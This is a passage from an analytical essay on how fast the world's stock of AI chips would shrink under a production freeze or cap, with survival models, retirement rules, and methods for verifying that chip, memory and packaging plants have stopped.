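Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had made a similar prediction. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, quoted him as saying that once Blackwell chips shipped in volume "you couldn't even give Hoppers away", referring to the generation that includes the H100. Huang was trying to sell Blackwells. Nvidia now argues the opposite, and has just as much commercial interest in doing so. In August 2026 its finance chief, Colette Kress, who has since become interim chief executive, said that cloud providers were using all the Nvidia computing power they had. Duprey reports that the company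 still ships Hopper parts.

The dispute over the $176 billion hardly matters for a freeze, because Burry's complaint is about the timing of profits. As Duprey points out, old chips could stay useful even if Burry is right. The A100 now rents for about a third of its original price and still makes money. Conversely, Rajgopal (2026) notes in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that working old chips don't prove that the accounting is right.

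Rajgopal also distinguishes several values that are confused in the dispute. Exit value is what a buyer would pay for the chip today, and replacement value is what the same computing capability would cost new. Burry's argument is mainly about how fast these two fall. Value in use is what the chip will earn in its owner's business, and Rajgopal considers it the right basis for deciding whether to keep a chip. Under a freeze, a chip's replacement value would stop falling, because nobody could buy the same capability new at a lower price. Its exit value would probably rise.

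### With no newer chips to buy

A freeze removes most of A in the retirement rule. An owner can still buy a better chip from another owner, but that only moves the chip between data centres and leaves the seller with power and space for an older one. A100s and H100s would stay in service until the value of their work fell below their running cost. At September 2026 rents, the value of an A100's work would have to fall by 61 to 75% to reach that point, and an H100's by about 85% if it also costs $0.40 an hour to run.

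V would probably move the other way. Rents on old chips fall largely because new chips do the same work more cheaply, and a freeze would end that. Better software would also keep increasing the work each chip can do. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) cites an estimate by the research firm Alpine Macro that software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Such speedups usually lower the price of each unit of work, but with the number of chips fixed and demand growing, owners would probably keep a good part of the gain.

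There is some evidence that scarcity raises the price of old chips. In the shortage of mid-2024, used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 each, according to Hashrate Index, and prices dropped sharply when supply grew. The shortage that began in late 2025 is more useful evidence. The price of one-year H100 contracts rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and by then cloud firms had sold all the H100s they offered on demand. CoreWeave also reported higher prices for A100s, and in August it signed an A100 contract that runs to 2029, when the oldest of those chips will be nine. The head of Silicon Data, a firm that tracks rental prices, told Yahoo Finance that rents for some older chips had risen even as newer generations arrived. The shortage hasn't ended. Eastmoney's *亚马逊AWS CEO：AI需求远未见顶 算力供给持续紧缺* (2026) reports that Garman described demand for computing power as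 far above supply at Amazon's annual cloud conference on 2 December.

This only partly supports the scarcity argument, because the supply of computing power was growing at more than double the previous year's pace. Rents rose because demand grew even faster. A freeze would restrict supply much more severely, but it could also weaken demand. Governments worried enough to stop chip production would probably restrict some uses of AI too, and investors who now pay for a lot of computing in the hope of later profits might lose interest. The 2026 rise also started from a low point, and the spot price of an H100 in September was still below the $3.60 of early 2025.

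In one respect, the 2026 shortage probably understates how much longer owners would keep old chips under a freeze. Kress expects supply to stay tight at least until Nvidia's 2028 fiscal year ends in January 2028, and Duprey warns that Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, could ease the shortage and weaken demand for old chips. Owners who expect relief in a year or two have little reason to spend much on old hardware, but a long freeze would give them one. Nobody has published how many old chips owners kept in 2026 that they would otherwise have scrapped, which is the figure needed to settle the question.

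Fast growth also means that owners lose little computing power by retiring old chips. If the computing power added each year grows 2.5-fold, as it has since 2024, one year's new chips have about 240 times the computing power of those made six years earlier. An owner who scraps every chip at six years old loses a fraction of 1% of what it adds that year. If production froze at the end of 2026, the chips turning six in 2032 would make up more than half of the total computing power, and no new chips would replace them. An owner who still scrapped chips at six years old would give up most of its business.

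### What could still push working chips out

Limited power is the most serious reason to expect some retirements during a freeze, because many of the newest chips would still be waiting for electricity when it began. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) says Amazon is reportedly taking in billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month, although some of its sites have no power for them yet. Amazon could replace its oldest chips with those racks. Until the backlog cleared, A would stay above zero and Kshirsagar's argument about revenue per kilowatt would hold.

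The backlog probably wouldn't last long, because data centres and power lines already under construction would still be finished after chip production stopped. Amazon added just under four gigawatts of capacity in the year to February 2026. Another year of building at that rate could power nearly three million older chips such as H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including their servers and cooling.

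High electricity prices alone wouldn't do much to retire chips. Power is only $0.05 of the A100's $0.40 hourly running cost, so a tenfold rise in electricity prices would bring that cost to about $0.86, still below the lowest A100 rent. A legal limit on the electricity that data centres may use would have a larger effect. Owners would have to choose which chips to run, and they would retire the oldest first because those do the least work per watt. However, a government would have to add this limit to the freeze as a deliberate policy.

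Chips could also be retired because they lose software support. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from CUDA, the software that most AI programs rely on, in August 2025, eight years after launch, and Azure retired its V100s the next month. If Nvidia kept to the same schedule, the A100 would lose support around 2028 and the H100 in the early 2030s. An unsupported chip still works with older versions of CUDA, but new AI models may not run on it without extra effort, and security fixes stop.

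Nvidia has ended support for old chips while it had new ones to sell. Under a freeze, its only customers for AI hardware support would be the owners of old chips, and they would be willing to pay for it. The governments that agreed to the freeze could order Nvidia to end support on a schedule, which might remove more computing power in the first few years than chip failures would. Chinese owners of smuggled Nvidia chips would be hard to affect this way, since they could keep running old versions of CUDA. Large American firms could probably write much of the missing software themselves, especially with AI doing most of the programming.

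Demand might also collapse. If the freeze came with a ban on large training runs, the chips used for training would move to other work and push rents down. If the five leading AI developers had released all the computing power they were using at the end of 2025, the supply available to everyone else would have grown from about 14 million to 20 million H100-equivalents. If rents fell in proportion, they would drop by 30%, about half the drop needed to make the cheapest A100 unprofitable. A crash in AI investment could push rents down further. Goedecke expects that firms short of cash would then keep running their existing chips, since they couldn't afford better ones and the old ones would still cover their costs.

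If rents did fall below running costs, owners would switch chips off, but most would have little reason to destroy them. An A100 that isn't worth $0.40 an hour to a cloud company may be worth more to a buyer abroad with cheaper space. Alpine Macro expects Chinese demand to absorb chips through the black market even where Beijing bans them. A government preparing to break the treaty would care even less about running costs. Chips that leave service for economic reasons stay in the world's stock unless the agreement requires owners to scrap them and inspectors check that they did.

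## How fast a frozen stock would shrink

The published proposals to limit chip production don't project, year by year, what would happen to the chips already in service. A simple calculation can estimate this from assumptions about how long chips stay in service and how fast production was growing before it stopped. The results below are illustrations based on these assumptions, not forecasts.

### Adding up the cohorts

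A cohort is all the chips made in the same year. The stock is the sum of all past cohorts, less the chips in each that have failed or retired. Call the computing power made in the last year before a freeze N₀, the computing power made in the year before that N₁, and so on. After t years of the freeze,

stock = N₀·s(t) + N₁·s(t+1) + N₂·s(t+2) + …

where s(x) is the share of a cohort still in service at age x. Without a freeze, each year would add a new cohort to this sum. A freeze sets the new cohorts to zero, so the stock can only fall. How fast it falls depends on the relative sizes of the old cohorts and on s, the survival curve.

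In the simplest survival curve, every chip leaves service when it turns six years old. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives three to six years as the likely lifespan of Nvidia chips, and most of the big cloud companies use six years as the accounting life. If output grew 50% a year before the freeze and the oldest yearly cohort has 1 million H100-equivalents, the next five cohorts have 1.5, 2.3, 3.4, 5.1 and 7.6 million, for a total stock of 20.8 million. Only the oldest cohort leaves in the first year of the freeze, which cuts the stock by 5%. The total loss reaches 12% after two years, 23% after three, 39% after four, 63% after five and 100% after six.

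If output had tripled every year instead, the six cohorts would be in the proportions 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243. The cumulative loss of computing power would be 0.3% after one year, 1% after two, 4% after three, 11% after four and 33% after five, and the remaining two-thirds would disappear in the sixth year.

Fast growth delays the fall because it leaves the stock very young. After years of tripling, two-thirds of the computing power is less than a year old when the freeze begins, and those chips have nearly their whole service lives ahead of them. The old chips that retire first were made when output was tiny. If output had been flat for six years before the freeze, the stock would lose an even sixth each year. For any growth factor g above 1 and service life L, the share lost after t years is

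(gᵗ − 1) / (gᴸ − 1)

Output has recently grown much faster than 50% a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips give about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so output would grow 50% a year if spending on chips rose by only about 15%. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that growth has slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year recently. They see some signs of a further slowdown, but these aren't statistically significant and may come from a lull between chip generations.

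With 2.5-fold annual growth before the freeze and a six-year chip life, the stock would have lost 0.6% in total after one year, 2% after two, 6% after three, 16% after four and 40% after five. The rest would go in year six. An older trend line in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, fitted to sales since 2022, gives growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The five-year loss would be 37% at the low end of that interval and 24% at the high end.

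Shortening the service life to four years makes the stock shrink sooner. At 2.5-fold growth, the stock has lost 4% after one year, 14% after two, 38% after three and everything after four. At 50% growth, the first three figures are 12%, 31% and 58%.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it at 3.9 years. That doesn't justify assuming a four-year lifetime under a freeze. Epoch notes that chips stay in wide use after that, and that they leave frontier training because developers buy newer ones. Under a freeze, developers would have to keep training on the chips they had.

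### A freeze at the end of 2026

The stock can be estimated from actual sales figures instead of smooth growth rates. The medians in Epoch AI's quarterly table add up to about 0.3 million H100-equivalents sold in 2022, 1.3 million in 2023 and 5.3 million in 2024. Adding the earlier estimates of 13 million for 2025 and 33 million for 2026 brings the stock to about 53 million.

The table leaves out chips sold before 2022 and covers only Nvidia and Google until 2024. In an earlier Epoch AI series that covers only Nvidia, the company's stock at the end of 2021 had less than a tenth of the computing power it reached three years later. Chips sold before 2022 therefore probably make up less than 1% of the stock at the end of 2026.

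If factories stopped making AI chips at the end of 2026 and every chip left service at six years old, the stock would lose about 1% of its computing power by the end of 2028, 3% by the end of 2029, 13% by the end of 2030 and 38% by the end of 2031. The remaining 62%, all from chips made in 2026, would leave service during 2032.

The 2026 cohort could be even larger. Steady 2.5-fold growth from the end of 2025 would put the stock at about 36 million in July 2026, but Liang's figures imply roughly 44 million. If the higher number is right, a larger share of the stock is new and the fall would come even later.

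How fast a frozen stock shrinks also depends on how computing power is measured. If a stock's raw computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, the chips added that year make up 62% of the total. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, and by that measure the newest chips make up 78%. A freeze after such a year would therefore leave about 62% of the raw computing power after five years, but 78% of the capacity to run agents.

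The sudden drop in the sixth year comes from assuming that every chip retires at the same age, but retirement ages vary with the owner and the chip. If a fifth of each cohort instead retired at each age from four to eight, the average would still be six years. At 2.5-fold growth, the stock would then shrink by 13% in three years, 32% in four, 52% in five and 71% in six, and the last chips would retire after eight. The decline would start earlier and be more gradual, but losing half the stock would still take about five years.

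The number of running chips would rise for the first year or so, because companies need time to install what they buy. Epoch AI estimates that if installation takes one quarter, only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. With a two-quarter lag, the figure drops to about 12 million. With a one-quarter lag, about 42 million H100-equivalents would be running at the end of 2026 and about 11 million would be waiting for installation. Owners would keep installing the waiting chips after production stopped, so the running stock would grow by about 25%. If chips last six years, it wouldn't fall back below 42 million until 2031.

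Freezing production early matters far more than the details of how chips retire. If the freeze came at the end of 2027 instead of 2026, and production kept growing 2.5-fold a year until then, chips made in 2027 would add about 82 million H100-equivalents, and the stock would start at about 135 million. With a six-year life, those chips would still be running at the end of 2032, five years into the freeze, and they alone would have more computing power than the whole stock had at the end of 2026.

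Growth also explains why old chips seem to disappear quickly today. Volta, Nvidia's 2017 generation, had 95% of the computing power in Epoch AI's Nvidia series in the third quarter of 2020 and 2% at the end of 2024. Its computing power in the series fell by only about a fifth over that time, and the rest of its decline in share came from the arrival of far more powerful chips. Epoch finds that Nvidia generations tend to drop below half of the total about four years after their introduction. Under a freeze, no new chips would arrive to reduce the old ones' share, which would stay as large as it was when the freeze began.

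### If chips leave only when they break

A freeze would remove most of the reasons owners have for retiring working chips. In the extreme case, they would run every chip until it failed for good. If a fixed share r of the working chips fails each year, the share left after t years is (1 − r)ᵗ. This formula doesn't depend on the chips' ages, so it holds regardless of how many were made in each year before the freeze.

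A constant failure rate gives the stock a half-life, the time in which it loses half its computing power:

half-life = ln 2 / −ln(1 − r)

A frozen stock that lost 9% of its chips a year, the rate Shilov calculated from Meta's Llama 3 training run, would halve in a little over seven years. Halving would take 84 years at 0.82% a year, the rate at which staff replaced H100s on the Delta cluster in Illinois, and about 190 years at 0.36%, Delta's rate for A100s.

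The two longest figures extrapolate from Delta's six failed cards, and no chip has been in service for nearly that long. Failure rates also change over time. On the Titan supercomputer, they jumped after more than two years with few failures. The very long half-lives are best read as evidence that breakage would barely shrink the stock in the first few years.

A two-stage survival curve is more realistic. Suppose chips fail at 2% a year for their first eight years and 20% a year after that. Both rates and the turning point are guesses. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year before the freeze, it would lose 13% in six years, half in about ten and 69% in twelve. Growth before the freeze also matters here because it determines how many chips are still in the first stage.

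### The cases compared

The table gives the percentage of the stock's computing power lost by the end of each year of a freeze. The last column assumes that chips leave the stock evenly through each year.

| How chips leave service | Yearly output before the freeze | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at six years | Grew 50% a year | 5 | 12 | 23 | 39 | 63 | 100 | 4.4 years |
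| All at six years | Grew 2.5-fold a year | 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 40 | 100 | 5.2 years |
| All at six years | Tripled each year | 0.3 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 33 | 100 | 5.3 years |
| All at six years | Estimated sales, 2022–2026 | under 1 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 38 | 100 | 5.2 years |
| All at four years | Grew 50% a year | 12 | 31 | 58 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.7 years |
| All at four years | Grew 2.5-fold a year | 4 | 14 | 38 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3.2 years |
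| All at four years | Tripled each year | 2.5 | 10 | 33 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3.3 years |
| 9% break each year | Any | 9 | 17 | 25 | 31 | 38 | 43 | 7 years |
| 2% break each year, then 20% from age eight | Grew 2.5-fold a year | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 10 years |
| 0.82% break each year | Any | 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 84 years |
| 0.36% break each year | Any | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 190 years |

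The most important assumption is what owners do with chips that still work. After six years, the loss is 100% if they retire every chip at six years old, but could be as little as 2% if they keep each chip until it breaks. With a six-year life, the loss after five years ranges from 33% to 63% depending on growth before the freeze, but it reaches 100% by the end of the sixth year in every case.

The rows where chips leave the stock only when they break are probably closer to what a freeze would do, because owners couldn't buy better chips. At a failure rate of 3% a year, a reasonable guess for busy commercial data centres, the stock would lose 17% in six years and 26% in ten. Owners would still retire some chips for lack of power or software support, so the true loss could be somewhat higher. If owners instead extended the fixed life from six to twelve years when the freeze began, they would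 retire no chips for six years, and a stock that had been growing 2.5-fold a year would have lost 6% after nine years.

For about the first four years of a freeze, losing 9% of chips to breakage each year would shrink the stock more than retiring every chip at six years old, assuming the stock had grown at recent rates beforehand. Breakage removes chips of all ages from the start, whereas retirement by age removes few until the large, recent cohorts get old.

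### Where the stock settles under a cap

A production cap replaces the zeros in the sum with a fixed yearly amount. Once all the chips from before the cap have gone, the stock consists of the last few years of capped output, and it stops changing:

settled stock = yearly output × service life

If production is capped at 10% of its level in the last year before the cap, and chips last six years, the stock settles at 60% of that last year's output. The fraction of the original stock that remains depends on how fast output had been growing. If output had grown 50% a year, the original stock was about 2.7 times the last year's output, so the cap leaves 22% of it. If output had tripled each year, the original stock was 1.5 times the last year's output, so the cap leaves 40%.

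Based on the 2026 estimates, the cap would cut production by nine-tenths, to 3.3 million H100-equivalents a year. After six years, the stock would settle near 20 million, about its level at the end of 2025, which would undo one year of growth.

The stock would also grow before it shrank. In each of the first three years, the capped factories would add more than was lost as the small early cohorts wore out, so the stock would climb from 53 million to about 61 million by the end of 2029. It would not fall below its starting point until 2031.

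Factories would have to make about 8.8 million H100-equivalents a year, or 27% of 2026 output, to hold the stock at 53 million if chips last six years. Any cap above that lets the stock grow. A cap at the 2026 level would let it rise to nearly 200 million, almost four times its starting size. Epoch AI similarly says the stock could keep growing for years even if companies stopped increasing their spending on computing.

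Longer service lives weaken a cap just as they weaken a freeze. If owners kept chips for twelve years, the stock under a cap of 3.3 million chips a year would settle at 40 million. If chips left service only by breaking, the stock would settle at yearly output divided by the failure rate, which is 37 million at 9% a year and 110 million at 3%. At 3%, the stock would double over decades even though the cap cut production by 90%. A cap of this size shrinks the 2026 stock from the start only if more than about 6% of chips leave service each year.

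All these figures assume that the cap limits computing power. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance has grown about 1.6-fold each year since 2015. If a cap instead limited the number of chips to a tenth of 2026 production, and performance kept growing at that pace, the chips permitted in 2031 would have slightly more computing power than all the chips made in 2026.

### Rules that set the pace

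Two additional rules would make the decline depend less on what owners choose to do.

The first is a compulsory retirement age, at which owners would have to scrap a chip even if it still worked. The fixed-life rows in the table would then describe a legal schedule instead of a guess about business habits. If the baseline declaration listed each chip's manufacturing date, each party could calculate the other's declared stock for years ahead.

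No single age limit would shrink the stock gradually, because most of the chips date from 2026. A six-year limit would remove only 3% of the stock by the end of 2029 and then 62% in 2032. A four-year limit would remove 37% by the end of 2029 and the rest in 2030. To spread out the loss, the parties would have to retire the 2026 chips in batches, for instance by dividing them by serial number and scrapping a quarter in each of four years.

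Combining a retirement age with a complete freeze would also bring the stock to zero on a known date. Hospitals, banks and search engines would lose their AI hardware, and governments would face great pressure to extend the limit as the date approached. A retirement age therefore makes more sense with a small annual production cap than with a complete freeze. If 3.3 million H100-equivalents could be made each year and chips were retired after six years, the stock would settle at about 20 million, however durable the chips were.

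The other rule is a replacement ratio, which requires owners to retire several old chips for each new one, so the stock falls with every purchase. Suppose the parties allowed 3.3 million H100-equivalents of new chips a year and required owners to retire three times as much. The stock would lose a net 6.6 million a year and fall by half in four years. Unlike a retirement age, the ratio takes effect in the first year even when nearly all the chips are new.

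The replacement ratio has to reflect computing power as well as the number of chips. In Epoch AI's table, an A100 counts as about 0.32 H100-equivalents and a B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, as about 2.5. An owner who replaced three A100s with one B200 would comply with a three-for-one rule but have about 2.7 times as much computing power as before. The owner would have to give up about eight A100s to avoid an increase.

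Trading three units of working computing power for one would be a poor deal for most owners at a time when nobody could buy more. Some would accept because new chips have better memory and links, or because they are short of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as an A100. But most owners would probably wait and hand in chips that had already broken. If the rule accepted broken chips and 3% of the stock failed each year, a three-for-one ratio would let owners replace a third of those losses, and the stock would fall by only 2% a year. A replacement ratio sets a firm pace of decline only if the parties also require a minimum number of retirements or accept only working chips.

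Both rules depend on verified disposal, because an owner could report a six-year-old chip as scrapped and keep running it, or sell it to someone outside the agreement. Inspectors would have to check each chip's serial number against the baseline declaration and watch someone destroy it. This would turn the build-down from a passive process into a programme for destroying chips on a delayed schedule, and it would need much the same inspectors as Greenblatt's proposal to destroy a share of the stock directly.

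The delay would help owners somewhat. They would have years of notice, and most of the big companies would already have written off a six-year-old chip in their accounts. Owners would still lose whatever the chip could have earned afterwards. The delay would also concentrate the inspectors' work. Under a six-year limit starting at the end of 2026, inspectors would have little to do before 2030, but in 2032 they would have to oversee the destruction of 33 million H100-equivalents. That is about 13 million chips if the average matched a B200, or around 36,000 a day.

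## Checking that factories have stopped making AI chips

Even a slow build-down works only if no new chips come in. Whether an agreement banned new AI chips or only capped them, each party would want to check for itself what the other's factories were making. Most writers on this subject consider that one of the easier parts of controlling AI, because the industry depends on so few companies and plants. But they mostly have in mind a system that tracks new chips as factories make them. Proving that a factory has stopped is easier than that in some ways and harder in others.

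### From silicon wafer to server

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a blank silicon disc 300 millimetres across, called a wafer. Lithography machines project the circuit design onto it layer by layer through patterned plates called masks. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. After about three months of processing, a saw cuts the wafer into dies, the pieces that become processors. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Scher and colleagues think only two or three of its plants can run the process used to make most AI chips in 2025.

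Memory makers build HBM by stacking thin memory dies and connecting them through tiny vertical holes. Almost all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging then puts the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer that wires them together. TSMC does most of this work too, and in *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) see no alternative to it at comparable scale or yield. After the finished chips are tested, server makers mount them in the machines that data centres buy.

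| Step | Firms and sites | What else the line makes | What an inspector could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML alone for EUV; a few firms for older types | Machines for every kind of advanced chip | Machines sold, moved and serviced |
| Processor wafers | TSMC for about 90% of advanced processors; a few rivals | Phone, computer and network chips | Wafers started, masks in use, dies per wafer |
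| High-bandwidth memory | Three large firms, mainly in South Korea, Japan and Taiwan | Ordinary memory on the wafer lines; almost nothing else on the stacking lines | Finished stacks |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC at a handful of sites in Taiwan; smaller lines elsewhere | Some network and server chips | Packages that contain HBM |
| Testing | TSMC and a few contractors, mostly in Taiwan | All kinds of chips | Chips passed and chips scrapped |
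| Server assembly | A dozen or so large makers with plants in several countries | Ordinary servers | Serial numbers |

Published counts of the fabs vary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number that make cutting-edge AI chips below 20, while *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) refers to dozens of highly advanced fabs. Aaron Scher co-wrote both papers, so the gap is probably due to different definitions, since some of these fabs make AI chips today and others only could. Even dozens would be a modest workload for inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material is not used for weapons, monitors more than 700 declared facilities.

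### How many wafers a million chips need

The largest die that a lithography machine can print in one exposure measures about 858 square millimetres. A wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for 82 such dies if rectangles fitted neatly on a disc. A standard correction for the wasted edge gives

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. For the largest dies this comes to about 60.

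Nvidia's B200 uses two dies of roughly that size, so a million chips like it need 2 million dies, or about 33,000 wafers. Large dies often have defects. Makers can still use some defective dies by switching off the faulty part, but if half of all dies were unusable, the million chips would take about 67,000 wafers.

Analysts estimate that in 2025 TSMC had the capacity to make more than 200,000 wafers a month on its five- and three-nanometre processes. At that rate, it could make the processors for a million AI chips in five to ten days. Those chips would have as much computing power as about 2.5 million H100s, more than China had at the end of 2025.

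The same arithmetic gives an estimate of AI's share of advanced chip production. If the 33 million H100-equivalents made in 2026 were all chips like the B200, factories needed about 440,000 processor wafers, or 37,000 a month before losses. That is a little under a fifth of TSMC's 2025 capacity, or somewhat over a third if half the dies failed. The real share is probably lower because capacity has grown. Most of the other wafers become processors for phones, laptops and ordinary servers, so closing every fab able to make AI processors would also stop production of most of the world's new phones.

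Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to estimate the most chips it could make. This works well for a small plant, but for a large one the limit is too loose to be useful. If an EUV machine can make 45,000 exposures a month and each wafer needs 15, one machine can handle 3,000 wafers a month. At that rate, about a dozen machines could have printed every AI processor made in 2026, ignoring losses, and ASML has sold a few hundred. An inspector who counts 30 of them in a fab therefore learns very little about whether it is making AI chips.

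### Memory and packaging as control points

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging lines are better places to enforce a freeze than fabs, because they make little that isn't for AI chips. Almost all HBM goes into AI chips, with some used in supercomputers and network hardware. Governments could close the HBM stacking lines and most of the advanced packaging lines without affecting the phone industry. Inspectors would then have to confirm that a few buildings were idle, which is much simpler than working out what a busy fab is making.

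Secretly making the memory for AI chips would also take more wafers than making the processors. A B200 carries eight HBM stacks, each with at least eight memory dies, so a million B200s need at least 64 million memory dies. At roughly 500 dies per wafer, that takes about 130,000 wafers, four times as many as the processors need. China's experience suggests that HBM is hard to copy, too. Epoch thinks Huawei could fall further behind Nvidia if it can't get foreign memory.

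Packaging is probably the weaker of the two control points. It uses older and cheaper equipment than fabs do, and several companies besides TSMC can do some version of it. Koopmanschap and Barten are right that nobody could match TSMC's scale or yield, but a government that wanted 50,000 secret chips wouldn't need to match either. It could also accept a high failure rate if it had plenty of dies, including any stored before the freeze.

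It would make sense to put most inspectors at the memory and packaging plants and monitor the processor fabs more lightly. Scher and colleagues would start by monitoring HBM, processor dies, every later production step, and key inputs such as EUV machines. Their proposed treaty would halt AI chip production at any plant where tracking isn't feasible. Plants that close or switch to other products would still be monitored until the treaty's technical body had overseen the change.

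### Inspectors inside the plant

Scher and Thiergart would combine human inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. They rate this as highly feasible in under a year, assuming governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they have low confidence in most of their ratings. Barnett and colleagues rate fab inspections slightly lower, as a measure that would take significant effort to implement. The lower rating seems more realistic, since no international inspectorate is publicly known to have done this in a chip factory.

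About 60 of the largest AI dies fit on a wafer, compared with around 600 phone processors, so inspectors could get a good idea of which a wafer holds from a photograph that doesn't show the circuits in any detail. A fab also can't change products without changing masks. For *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed someone with experience in chip manufacturing, who said that many people in the company would normally know about a change to a chip's masks, because it needs several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. That would make whistleblowers and staff interviews useful. However, the interviewee was describing a company's normal procedures, and a government could order a fab to skip them.

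Checking what leaves the plant is harder for chips than for missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases x-ray it. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent. They think today's AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips, but say a chip's function is generally hard to judge from the outside. Chips are also so small that one box of 25 wafers, the standard load for moving them around a fab, can hold the processors for 750 two-die chips, or nearly 1,900 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would have to check every box that left the building. Fabs already track each box by computer, so inspectors could compare a sample of boxes with the plant's records, but the plant's owner controls those records.

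Trade secrets are a serious obstacle to inspections. TSMC makes chips for companies that compete with one another, and its process recipes are among its most valuable assets. Wasil and colleagues note that governments may see inspections as intrusive, and suggest giving inspectors only the access they need to check for a violation. In a chip plant, this could mean letting them count dies and HBM stacks but not see the machine settings. Nuclear inspectors have worked under similar limits for decades, with staff from the inspected country beside them at all times. China might also worry that inspectors would see which foreign machines its fabs use, and that the US government could use that information to tighten its export controls.

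### Watching from outside

Inspectors could check a complete shutdown from outside. A working fab uses a lot of electricity and water, gives off heat, and has thousands of people and a steady flow of deliveries passing through its gates. Barnett and colleagues propose a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause on making new AI chips. They give verified shutdown of fabs, by satellite and electricity monitoring, their highest readiness rating, and say that rival states could confirm "with ease" that no one was producing new cutting-edge chips.

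Their confidence is justified only for plants that shut completely. A fab that switches from AI processors to phone chips looks the same from space and draws about the same power. Barnett and colleagues do not say whether fabs that also make phone chips would close. If those fabs stayed open, inspectors would have to go inside, which Barnett and colleagues consider harder. Even an idle fab might be hard to identify remotely, because its owner would probably keep the clean rooms running to protect the machines.

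Baker and colleagues are warier of satellites. They list satellite and aerial images among the measures that are either very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade, and use them only to support stronger measures. They were thinking mainly of data centres, which are easier to disguise than fabs, so the two groups may disagree less than it seems.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that satellites, spies and other methods that need no cooperation can show roughly what another state is building, such as its investments in computing and power, but not what its computers are calculating. They conclude that nobody could verify rules on computations in data centres today, though five years of serious work might change that. Hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is physical. By their reasoning, a production freeze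 should be easier to check than a limit on training runs, since it concerns buildings and objects, but they don't assess such a freeze in their summary of findings.

States could also track chip-making equipment. ASML knows where it delivered each EUV machine, and owners depend on it for parts and service. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, moving chip-making machines between countries would need the agreement of every member of its Executive Council, initially the United States and China. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set a useful precedent by making the country buy nuclear-related goods through a channel monitored by the UN Security Council. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) calls this channel the deal's one new monitoring method. Raw materials are harder to track. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a system for tracking them would take one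 to three years to set up, and doubt that the materials are specific enough to AI chips to make it worthwhile.

### Zero is easier to check than a number

Under a total freeze, any newly made AI chip is a violation, and a photograph showing its date code or a whistleblower with a shipping record could be enough to prove it. Under a production cap, inspectors have to count every chip, and a violator can hide illegal chips among legal ones.

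Defective dies make it hard to verify how many chips a fab produces. Suppose a cap allows 3.3 million H100-equivalents a year, a tenth of 2026 output. That is about 1.3 million chips like the B200, which need 2.6 million good dies. A fab that tells inspectors half its dies fail would be allowed to start 88,000 wafers a year. If only 40% actually failed, it would have about 530,000 extra good dies, enough for 264,000 more chips and a fifth more computing power than the cap allows. To prevent this, inspectors would have to test a sample of the scrap themselves and watch the plant destroy the rest.

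As a second check, inspectors could count HBM stacks at the memory plants. Those 264,000 chips would need 2.1 million stacks, so the fab could then use its extra dies only if the memory maker cheated too. The two companies would often be in different countries, as TSMC and the South Korean memory makers are, which makes collusion much less likely.

After chips leave the packaging plant, inspectors can track them by sampling. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips at each stage from manufacture to destruction. The samples can be fairly small. If an owner has diverted 1% of the registered chips, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 95% for a sample of 300. But sampling from a register can't find chips that a factory never entered in it, so it does not replace inspectors at the plants.

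Hardly anyone has worked out how to verify a cap on chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. By their count, two include production caps and three include inspections of chip plants, but none includes both. Scher and colleagues' treaty comes closest to combining them. It would allow limits on yearly production and have inspectors monitor chip plants, but Koopmanschap and Barten class that monitoring as tracking instead of inspection.

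With a cap, the plants stay open under supervision, so inspectors know where the staff and machines are. A freeze would leave many skilled people out of work and much equipment unused. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and suggest that governments keep track of them. Such tracking would matter more after a freeze.

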